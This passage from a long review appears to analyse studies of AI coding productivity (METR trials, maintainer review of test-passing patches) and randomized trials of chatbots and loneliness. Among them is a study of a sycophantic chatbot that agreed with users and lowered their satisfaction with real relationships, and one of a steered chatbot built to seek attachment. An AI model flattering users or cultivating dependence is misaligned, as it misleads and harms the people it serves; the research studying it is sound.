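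The order of tasks, which Recht also criticized, is harder to dismiss, because programmers chose it after learning which tasks allowed AI. They might have saved the tasks without AI for times when they felt fresh. Nobody reported doing so, but METR couldn't observe their whole working day. The order could also matter if programmers sped up as they got back into the code. On Denicola's list, for example, six of the first ten tasks allowed AI, compared with three of the last nine, so speeding up would have made AI look worse than it was. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about one time in four, so his list isn't evidence of a pattern across the group.

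### Code that passes tests and code that a project accepts

The slowdown also surprised people because AI did well on benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. To investigate the gap between benchmarks and the trial, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two projects in the trial: stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

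METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agent passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). This is close to the rate METR's time horizon would predict for tasks of this length, so writing working code for the trial's tasks doesn't seem to have been unusually hard for AI. METR staff also reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and found none that the project could have accepted without changes.

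Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed. A maintainer has to check for all of these problems, while automatic tests check for few of them.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes to repair an average attempt. METR doesn't discuss the difficulty of reconciling these figures with a slowdown. If a task takes 78 minutes by hand and an agent's attempt takes 42 minutes to repair, using the agent should save about half an hour. For AI to cause a slowdown, prompting, waiting and working out what was wrong would have to take longer than that.

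The repair estimates probably understate the time a programmer in the trial would have needed, because METR's reviewers could refer to the finished human solution, while the programmers had to find the faults themselves. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls the estimates very rough. So the follow-up explains why passing tests saved less work than benchmark scores suggested, but it doesn't fully explain why AI slowed the work.

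*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) repeated the comparison with actual maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR expressed each model's score as a share of that 68%. A model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

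After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. Some rejected changes had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions, much like the tests Denicola had to correct. Others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The newer Claude models in the study mostly had fewer of these serious faults, and the most recent model dated from late 2025, so these rates are out of date for current agents.

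METR says only that the gap perhaps makes the 2025 slowdown "slightly less surprising". That caution is justified because the agents in both follow-ups had one attempt and no human advice, while the programmers in the trial could correct the AI as it worked, reject its code or write the change themselves.

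## 2025 and 2026: loneliness trials that compare chatbots with people, games and journals

Everyone in the four-week ChatGPT trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show how lonely they would have been without one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran trials in which some people texted a fellow student, kept a journal, played word games or went without AI. People who got a chatbot for two or three weeks ended up about as lonely as people who kept a journal or played games. When regular users gave up AI for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely, though uneven dropout weakens that result.

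### A classmate, a chatbot or one sentence a day

Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student a daily task for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-semester student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. Everyone filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

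The researchers instructed the chatbot, Sam, to listen actively and act as a supportive friend. Li says in Hepburn's interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam also remembered earlier conversations. Students in both texting groups had to send at least one message a day, and they averaged eight to ten. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a classmate and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

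Sam's users became 2% less lonely, but they did no better than the journal writers, and their loneliness fell by 7 percentage points less than that of the students who texted a classmate. Without those two groups, we might have attributed the 2% drop to the chatbot.

The journal writers were an active comparison group, which means they did another activity instead of waiting. They got the same daily check-in as Sam's users and also had to think about their day, so neither the check-in nor the reflection can explain a difference between the groups. The match wasn't perfect, since writing one sentence takes much less time than exchanging ten messages.

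If the groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students. A trial of this size will more often than not miss a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations, unless starting scores make the comparison much more precise. Sam may therefore have helped a little more than the journal did. UBC News gives no dropout figure, which makes the result harder to judge.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the students who texted a classmate had met their partner briefly in the laboratory before the texting began. A third of them exchanged contact details, and a classmate can also suggest having lunch together. The trial is good evidence for introducing new students to each other, but it doesn't show whether the same messages would have helped less if a machine had written them.

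The researchers used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy. Sam scored higher than the human partners, but students scored lower when talking to Sam than when talking to each other. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. That would explain the result, but the trial didn't test it because it didn't vary students' chances to give support.

Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than the journal writers felt after writing their sentence. This resembles the short-term relief that De Freitas and colleagues had measured. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 14% of Sam's users kept chatting, compared with 33% of the human pairs and 3% of the journal writers.

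Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as the elderly. There is too little evidence on older people to tell. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis that also covers robots, found only three trials that measured loneliness, with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups. The combined estimate was a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23.

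### Replika or Wordle

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, matched the time spent on each activity more closely. They randomly assigned 183 people to text with the companion chatbot Replika or play the New York Times' online word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done so and earned bonuses for regular use. Both groups averaged 6.6 days of use a week. Dropout was modest and fairly even, with 12 of 90 people leaving the chatbot group and 16 of 93 leaving the games group.

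The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with 78 people finishing in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Replika's users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the other group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people, though the questions weren't limited to human company.

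Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, compared with 14 of 65 Replika users who had kept chatting. The paper describes this as 40% more people, but it is nearly three times as many. This is some evidence against the fear that companion chatbots quickly hook ordinary users. But word games like Wordle are popular because people like to play them every day, so a chatbot could be less habit-forming than these games and still be quite habit-forming.

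### Seeing the chatbot as human-like

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a result about how human-like participants found Replika. They asked participants how much Replika could feel pain, plan, be conscious and so on, and averaged the answers into a score. People who had wanted company more on day 1 gave Replika higher scores, and people who gave higher scores reported that it had affected their relationships more.

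Guingrich and Graziano then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, called the mediator. Here the mediator is human-likeness, and the calculation is

$$0.29 \approx 0.13 + 0.54 \times 0.30$$

The total link between wanting company and reported impact is 0.29. Of that, 0.16 runs through human-likeness and 0.13 does not. The 0.16 is the product of the link from wanting company to human-likeness (0.54) and the link from human-likeness to impact (0.30).

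The link between human-likeness and impact is much weaker evidence than the randomized comparison with word games, because people weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as human-like. The calculation uses only the 78 people who finished in the chatbot group, so it is effectively a small survey within the trial. People who like new technology might rate Replika highly on every question, which would link human-likeness to impact even if neither affected the other.

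At least part of the link between attributing human qualities to Replika and reporting that it affected one's relationships probably comes from how people answer questionnaires. In the control group, people who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more, though word games are unlikely to affect relationships by seeming human. The correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika. How human people found Replika didn't predict their scores on the separate social health questionnaire, which didn't ask about the chatbot.

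The abstract also calls the finding a possible "cause for concern", although participants who saw Replika as more human-like were more likely to say it had helped their relationships. To learn whether human-likeness itself matters, researchers have to vary it at random.

### Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They enrolled 2,028 British adults and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring of 2025. Of these, 1,820 (90%) reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions of the chatbot. Dropout is therefore a much smaller problem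 than in the ChatGPT trial, which kept 39% of its participants.

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings anyone can modify. Such a model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues trained a fixed list called a steering vector and added a multiple of it at one of the middle layers:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's own list, *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot was warm, showed emotion and talked about experiences of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at zero it behaved as usual. Each participant got one of five settings from −1 to 1. In simulated conversations, asking the model to act more like a friend or a tool easily overrode written instructions but hardly changed the style set by steering, so participants couldn't easily undo their random assignment.

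On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below zero) after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. They didn't find the warm versions any more helpful.

Warmth also made people more attached. Users of the warm versions felt more understood (by 10 points), were sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6 points) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship (by 6 points). These effects were greatest at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot would be at λ = 0.28.

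Kirk and colleagues also argue that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. The evidence for this is weaker. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than a deepening bond. The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and sadness had risen or fallen. About 23% liked the chatbot less but were sadder to part with it, and warmer chatbots led to one more such person for every 23 users. But this method counts slight changes the same as large ones, so it doesn't show that one person in 23 became dependent.

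At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare them with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, and say that a month of use made people twice as likely to say goodbye. They base this on an odds ratio of 2.02, which implies about 44% against 28%, or roughly 1.6 times as likely. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

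Warmth made no detectable difference to well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects within a month.

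This also bears on Guingrich and Graziano's theory. The warm versions moved people 14 points along a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", but their social health hardly changed. So for the average person, seeing a chatbot as a friend probably has little effect on their relationships with other people within four weeks.

The abstract's claim that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" to psychosocial health is stronger than the trial supports. Everyone in the month-long trial had a chatbot, so the random comparison shows only that a warm chatbot was no better than a cold one. The group closest to a no-AI control had a single conversation and wasn't randomly assigned. People who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as that group, and people who debated British politics had slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard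 deviations. The interval printed for that estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied flattery instead of warmth. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an AI every other day or used no AI for the study. Depending on the group, the AI agreed with people, stayed neutral or challenged them. By the end, those with the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. This result compares two chatbot groups and leaves out the group without AI, so it measures the effect of flattery and not of having a chatbot.

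The part about effort comes from another experiment, in which 592 people had a single conversation and then predicted how hard it would be to feel understood by someone close to them. The paper's full title says this happens "over time", but that experiment didn't follow anyone over time.

### Regular users give up AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, whereas the trials above all gave people a chatbot to use. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. Of the people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

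Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), which implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their general well-being and working hours didn't clearly change. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so most were not giving up a companion. Some people wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

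The trial's weak point is uneven dropout. In the two-week group, 14% didn't complete the final survey, compared with 26% in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues had hoped that asking both groups to give up AI would keep dropout even, but they paid $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. The larger payment probably kept some people in the trial who would otherwise have left.

David Lee's method for handling uneven dropout suits this case better than it suited the ChatGPT trial, because the money gives a clear reason for assignment to affect staying in one direction. The share of finishers in the two-week group who would have left the one-day group is

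$$\frac{0.859 - 0.743}{0.859} \approx 0.135$$

or about 36 of 263 people. If final loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the 36 loneliest or the 36 least lonely shifts the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect could then lie anywhere from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.15. Using people's starting scores would narrow that range, but the result is small enough for dropout alone to have produced it.

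Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts. That correction works if people with the same recorded traits are equally lonely whether they stay or leave. It fails if, for example, people in the one-day group were more likely to quit once they started going out more.

Participants also knew that they had given up AI, and those who went without it for two weeks may have looked for signs that doing so had helped them. The researchers sensibly had the control group give up AI for a day, but that probably didn't raise expectations as much as two weeks would.

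The follow-up two weeks later is hard to interpret. The gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, although the two-week group could use AI again. They reported using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records of those who shared them showed no clear difference. People may have kept up new social habits, or further dropout may have changed the makeup of the sample, since only 442 of the original 625 participants answered.

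### What each comparison measures

Each trial compared two particular ways of spending a few weeks rather than measuring the effect of chatbots in general, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

| Trial | What it compared | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues | Chatbot and one-sentence journal | Whether a chatbot adds anything to a short daily routine |
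| Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues | Chatbot and fellow student | Whether a chatbot can stand in for a new acquaintance |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | Whether chatting differs from another solitary pastime |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold chatbots | Whether the chatbot's manner matters |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable and neutral chatbots | Whether flattery matters |
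| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Whether everyday AI use affects people who already have the habit |

Adding ten minutes of Replika might leave loneliness unchanged because people would have spent those ten minutes alone anyway. Giving up every AI assistant changes much more of the day, including how people get help at work. So giving up AI could have a small benefit even if adding a companion chatbot does no harm.

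People in the control group may also use chatbots, in which case the trial measures the effect of extra use. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025) in which 89 people had emotional or social conversations with a chatbot for ten minutes a day, while 60 others used the internet and AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Control groups that don't use AI will become harder to find as more people adopt it, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues recommend trials that take it away.

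### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

None of these trials assigned a task for longer than five weeks, and researchers can't randomly make people lonely to see whether they turn to a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long survey of 2,149 adults by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, covers both gaps, but without random assignment. In simplified form, such a survey estimates two equations:

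$$L_{\text{next}} = aL_{\text{now}} + bU_{\text{now}}$$

$$U_{\text{next}} = cU_{\text{now}} + dL_{\text{now}}$$

*L* is loneliness and *U* is use of chatbots for company. If *b* is positive, then among people who are equally lonely now, those who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If *d* is positive, lonelier people tend to use chatbots more later. For emotional isolation, both links were positive, and Folk told 404 Media that they were small and about equal.

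Measuring chatbot use before loneliness rules out the simplest mistake, which is to blame chatbots for loneliness that led people to use them. Something else could still cause both, even though Folk and Dunn accounted for some major life events. For example, someone who starts working nights may begin chatting to an AI within weeks and lose touch with friends over the following months. The job would then have caused both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

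Imprecise measurement can also produce a false link, which may be why chatbot use clearly predicted loneliness only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question. Two people can give the same answer even though one is lonelier. If lonely people turn to chatbots, the lonelier person will tend to use them more and to give lonelier answers next time, so chatbot use will seem to predict loneliness even if it has no effect. A broader measure, like the one Folk and Dunn used for social connection, leaves less room for this error. But the two measures also cover different things, so imprecision may not be the whole explanation.

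Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Folk also advised 404 Media against describing the result as a "spiral". The Star was less careful in *Lonely?* (2026), which answered the question of whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely with "a pretty clear no".

Surveys also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, but only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. According to its title, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. The researchers used a statistical correction for the dropouts, but it depends on assumptions about why they didn't return. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, which a trial of a few weeks could not have detected.

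Zhao and colleagues' data offer a partial check on the ChatGPT trial's finding that heavier users ended up lonelier. If long hours with AI cause loneliness, the heaviest users should benefit most from giving it up. They didn't benefit noticeably more than light users, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. The check is too imprecise to rule out a link as small as the ChatGPT trial's, which was 0.04 standard deviations in loneliness for each standard deviation of daily use, because it could have missed a difference of up to about 0.09.

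## METR's second trial: programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, a month after publishing its first result, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. When allowed to use AI, the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR considers both figures unreliable, because a growing share of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for.

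Becker, Rush and colleagues announced these problems in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. By then METR had data from 57 programmers, who had worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories (online stores for a project's files). The typical participant had ten years' experience. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects than the original group, including smaller and newer ones.

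METR again randomized individual tasks, but it paid programmers $50 an hour instead of $150. Programmers had also begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do a whole task while the programmer works on something else.

### The raw results

| | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
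| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR writes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time.

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant. Judging by the width of the interval, a result at least as far from zero as 18% would occur about one time in six if AI made no difference. The gap between returning and new programmers could easily be chance too, but it is slightly surprising, because METR had named large and complex projects as a likely cause of the first slowdown, and the new recruits included people from smaller projects.

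Averaging the two groups' results, weighted by precision, gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

The evidence that AI's effect has changed since the first trial looks stronger than the evidence that AI now saves time. On the logarithmic scale, the returning programmers' estimate is 0.37 below the first trial's result, with a standard error of about 0.16. If AI's effect had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance only two or three times in a hundred. But this compares the first trial's 16 programmers with the ten of them who chose to come back, and those ten also chose which tasks to submit, at a third of the old pay. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* gives another reason not to treat the difference as a measurement of progress, since repeated trials could vary widely even if AI stayed the same.

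### People who declined

A randomized trial needs participants who will accept either assignment. One programmer from the first trial, invited to return, told METR, "I'm torn," because they wanted to help update the data but also liked using AI. Another said that doing too much by hand was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

The programmers who declined tended to expect the most from AI. If they were right about how much it helped them, the trial lost the people with the largest gains, and its estimate of AI's benefit is too low.

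A programmer's refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they prefer working with it, but weaker evidence that it makes them faster. They may also refuse because the work feels easier with AI or because they are out of practice at coding without it. METR's view that the missing programmers gained more from AI than the others is plausible, but it relies on the kind of expectations that its first trial had shown to be unreliable.

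METR concludes from its interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that lower pay probably contributed. Because the tools and the pay changed at the same time, the trial can't separate their effects.

### Tasks that never reached the coin toss

Programmers who did take part chose which tasks to submit. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of them said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

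An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A programmer has 100 tasks, each of which would take an hour by hand. AI would save 60% of the time on 30 of them and 4% on the other 70. The programmer submits only those 70.

| | Submitted | Withheld | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without AI | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Hours with AI | 67.2 | 12 | 79.2 |
| Saving | 4% | 60% | about 21% |

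The trial would find a saving of 4%, which would be correct for the submitted tasks. Random assignment makes the comparison among those tasks fair, but it doesn't affect which tasks programmers submit. Recruiting ten times as many programmers who behaved the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 4%.

The error would be larger if the withheld tasks were also longer. If each took two hours without AI, the true saving would be about 30%, but the trial would still show 4%.

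The survey figure is a share of programmers, though, not of tasks. If everyone had the same number of tasks and 40% of programmers each held back a quarter of theirs, only 10% of all tasks would be missing. With the savings from the example, the true saving would then be just under 10%. METR thinks selection affected a minority of both programmers and tasks, which limits the error, but it doesn't know how many tasks people held back or how long they would have taken. Methods for bounding the effect of dropouts don't help because they require a count of everyone who started, and there is no record of tasks that were never submitted.

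One programmer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The lower pay could have made this problem worse. Suppose this programmer values a free hour at $100. A submitted task has an even chance of taking 2 hours or 20, so it takes 11 on average, nine more than it would with AI outside the trial. Those nine hours are worth $900 to the programmer. At the new rate of $50 an hour, the trial would pay $550 on average for the task, so the programmer would do better to hold it back. At the old rate of $150, it would pay $1,650, and the programmer would do better to submit it. The same belief about AI could therefore bias the sample of tasks at the new rate but not at the old one.

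### Problems after the coin toss

METR judged the remaining problems less severe. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one programmer finished none of those tasks.

This too would tend to make AI look worse than it was. Suppose AI makes no difference and that, with or without it, eight tasks out of ten take an hour and two unexpectedly take five hours. The average is 108 minutes both ways. If programmers give up on the two long tasks only when they have to do them by hand, the average without AI falls to 60 minutes, and AI seems to add 80% to the time. The programmers' forecasts can't correct for this when nobody foresaw that a task would be long. The real losses were surely much smaller, and METR could at least count the unfinished tasks in each condition and calculate bounds.

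Agents also made it difficult to record time. Programmers told METR that they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running. Suppose an agent works on one task for 40 minutes while the programmer completes another by hand, and the programmer then spends ten minutes checking the agent's work. A programmer who logs the agent's task from start to finish will record 50 minutes, though it took only ten minutes of the programmer's time.

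People can also report too little time if they log only the final check and forget the minutes they spent writing instructions, answering the agent's questions and getting back into the other task. Double counting seems the more likely mistake, but METR has no direct measure of either. In the first trial, it could compare reported times with screen recordings, which works well when a person does one thing at a time. A recording of someone supervising three agents doesn't show which task each minute belongs to.

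### Different work and different quality

The trial relied on a task staying the same whether or not the programmer used AI. Some programmers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of task with agents, choosing work that suited AI. Others said the finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in code quality or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.

Differences in code quality could bias the estimate in either direction. Comparing only the time taken understates the benefit of AI when programmers use it to do extra work, such as adding thorough tests, and overstates it when the code written with AI is worse.

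The change in the kind of work also makes it harder to decide what a productivity trial should measure. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes AI's effect on the speed of the tasks people used to do, on the speed of the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. These effects can differ widely. For example, a programmer who used to spend the day fixing faults, which AI makes 1.1 times as fast, might now use an agent to build small custom tools instead. Each tool would have taken ten hours by hand and now takes one, but it is worth only as much as two hours of fixing faults. AI therefore makes the new work ten times as fast but only doubles the value the programmer produces in an hour.

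These numbers are invented, but their order holds for any programmer who chooses sensibly. Such a programmer will switch to the new work only if it is worth more than doing the old work with AI, so the gain in value is at least the gain on old tasks. It is also less than the gain on new tasks, because the new work wasn't worth doing by hand.

METR's second trial measured something between the first two. Programmers submitted work they were doing in late 2025, which AI had already influenced, but left out some work they would do only with AI. So even if everyone had followed the rules, the trial would not have shown how much more valuable their work had become.

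### Looking for larger gains in the data

An outside analyst used METR's published data to check whether the selection METR described could matter much. If AI's time saving were about the same for every task and programmer, it would matter little which ones were missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates an overall time saving of 6% and then looks for variation around it.

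On tasks where programmers predicted before random assignment that AI would save at least an hour, it saved an estimated 12% of the time, compared with 5% on the rest. In a separate model that lets the effect vary by programmer, the average saving is 7% and the largest for any programmer is 25%.

The split between tasks fits METR's account because it suggests that programmers have some idea where AI will help and hold back tasks with larger gains. METR saw a similar pattern in its first trial. But TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger gap. The threshold also favors long tasks, because it is based on hours saved rather than the share of time saved. A ten-hour task that the programmer expects to finish in nine hours with AI passes it, while a one-hour task expected to take five minutes does not.

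To roughly estimate the saving across all the work, TFD assumes that half the tasks and half the programmers are missing. It assigns the missing tasks the extra saving found on tasks with high forecasts, and the missing programmers the saving of the best performer in the trial. This gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD says this figure doesn't correct for selection and is not a best guess.

Two of the assumptions raise the figure. Half is more than the minority METR describes, and it's unlikely that every absent programmer matched the best one present. Another assumption lowers the figure, because it treats the missing tasks as similar to the most promising ones people submitted. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving TFD estimates from the trial. The 20% figure shows that a modest raw result is compatible with a much larger true saving, but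 it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### Two misreadings

After the February announcement, some people posted that METR's follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects them by pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. The 18% estimate also comes from only ten of the 57 programmers, and its interval includes a 9% slowdown.

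METR describes its 18% estimate as a likely lower bound, which accounts for the direction of the bias but not for chance. If the ten programmers happened to draw easier tasks when they could use AI, the true saving on the submitted tasks might be nil. Including the withheld tasks would raise the saving by an unknown amount.

The update repeats the 19% slowdown as the result for the tools of early 2025. Others reported that it had confirmed the slowdown, but both new estimates point to a time saving, and METR's conversations with participants also suggested that AI was helping more than before. The second trial doesn't refute the first either, because it tested different tools and its intervals leave room for a small slowdown on the tasks that people submitted.

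METR's summaries differ in emphasis. In its February announcement, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, while its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. These statements are compatible if the first is about the size of the change and the second is about whether there was one. The February wording fits the results better, because the trial's data alone don't clearly rule out zero effect.

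### Designs for people who won't give up AI

Practical controlled experiments are still possible, although *METR's developer productivity research* doubts it on the grounds that everyone now uses AI. Programmers completed hundreds of tasks under METR's rules, and researchers elsewhere persuaded most of a group of regular ChatGPT users to go without AI for two weeks for $80. But professional programmers lose more by avoiding AI than those users did, and the loss grows as the tools improve. Of the six ways forward METR listed, three are experiments and the others rely on surveys, records of ordinary work, or tests of AI agents on their own.

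One option is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher pay. A programmer who won't give up AI for half of several months' work might do so for a week. A short trial could also cover everything a person does that week, so participants couldn't choose which tasks to submit. Money is an obstacle, though not an enormous one. If tasks took two hours on average, as in the first trial, 800 of them would cost about $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. The greater drawbacks are that a week is too short to learn much about how habits change, and that programmers could postpone the work AI helps with most until the trial ended.

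METR could also randomize programmers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then know before starting a task whether they could use AI on it. But METR expects more people would refuse to take part, and Microsoft's Copilot trial had already ended early because the control group asked for the tool.

Such a trial would also lose the precision that comes from comparing each programmer's tasks with one another. If typical times vary between programmers by about 30%, and tasks scatter as widely as in the first trial, METR would need about four times as many programmers to make up for that. Of the three experiments, this one seems the least suited to METR's problem, because it would make programmers less likely to hold back tasks but more likely to refuse.

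If researchers assign everyone the same task, programmers can't hold tasks back, but they may still refuse to do it without AI. This design also gives up what was new about METR's first trial, which was that programmers did their own work on code they knew.

Comparing a new model with an older one avoids that refusal, because every participant gets some AI. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes this, with about 50 tasks per round and different engineers each time, so that nobody repeats a task. It estimates that testing each new model would cost around $10,000. The post also describes two weaknesses of this design. People stop doing the tasks that a new model automates, so a task chosen today may soon be unimportant. AI companies also train their models on work that is easy to specify and check. Researchers tend to pick the same kind of work, so the measured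 gain will probably be larger than the gain in ordinary jobs.

METR tried a version of this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further, run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

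The eight hours counted only active human time, which should reduce the confusion over minutes when an agent is working alone. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so the concern raised on LessWrong about checkable work applies to it. The pilot also didn't measure how long anyone would have taken without AI. Multiplying the results for successive pairs of models could track progress, but only if someone has measured the starting point against no AI and the tasks remain comparable.

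A speedup defined this way also depends on how quickly progress levels off. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 22 in the first 4.4 hours, then spend the rest of the day getting it to 20. If people with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, the calculation gives a speedup of 1.8 times, although their script is only two minutes faster than the other group's at that point.

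## 2026: measuring coding agents with surveys, transcripts and company data

METR's second trial became unreliable because many programmers would not work without AI. METR's November pilot randomly assigned people to a newer or an older model, so nobody worked without AI. When nobody does, researchers have to estimate how the work would have gone without it. In 2026 some researchers asked the workers for this estimate, one used a language model to make it, and others compared a company's progress with its own past. Their results ranged from no significant speedup at Google DeepMind to a thirteenfold time saving for one METR employee.

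### What 349 technical workers reported

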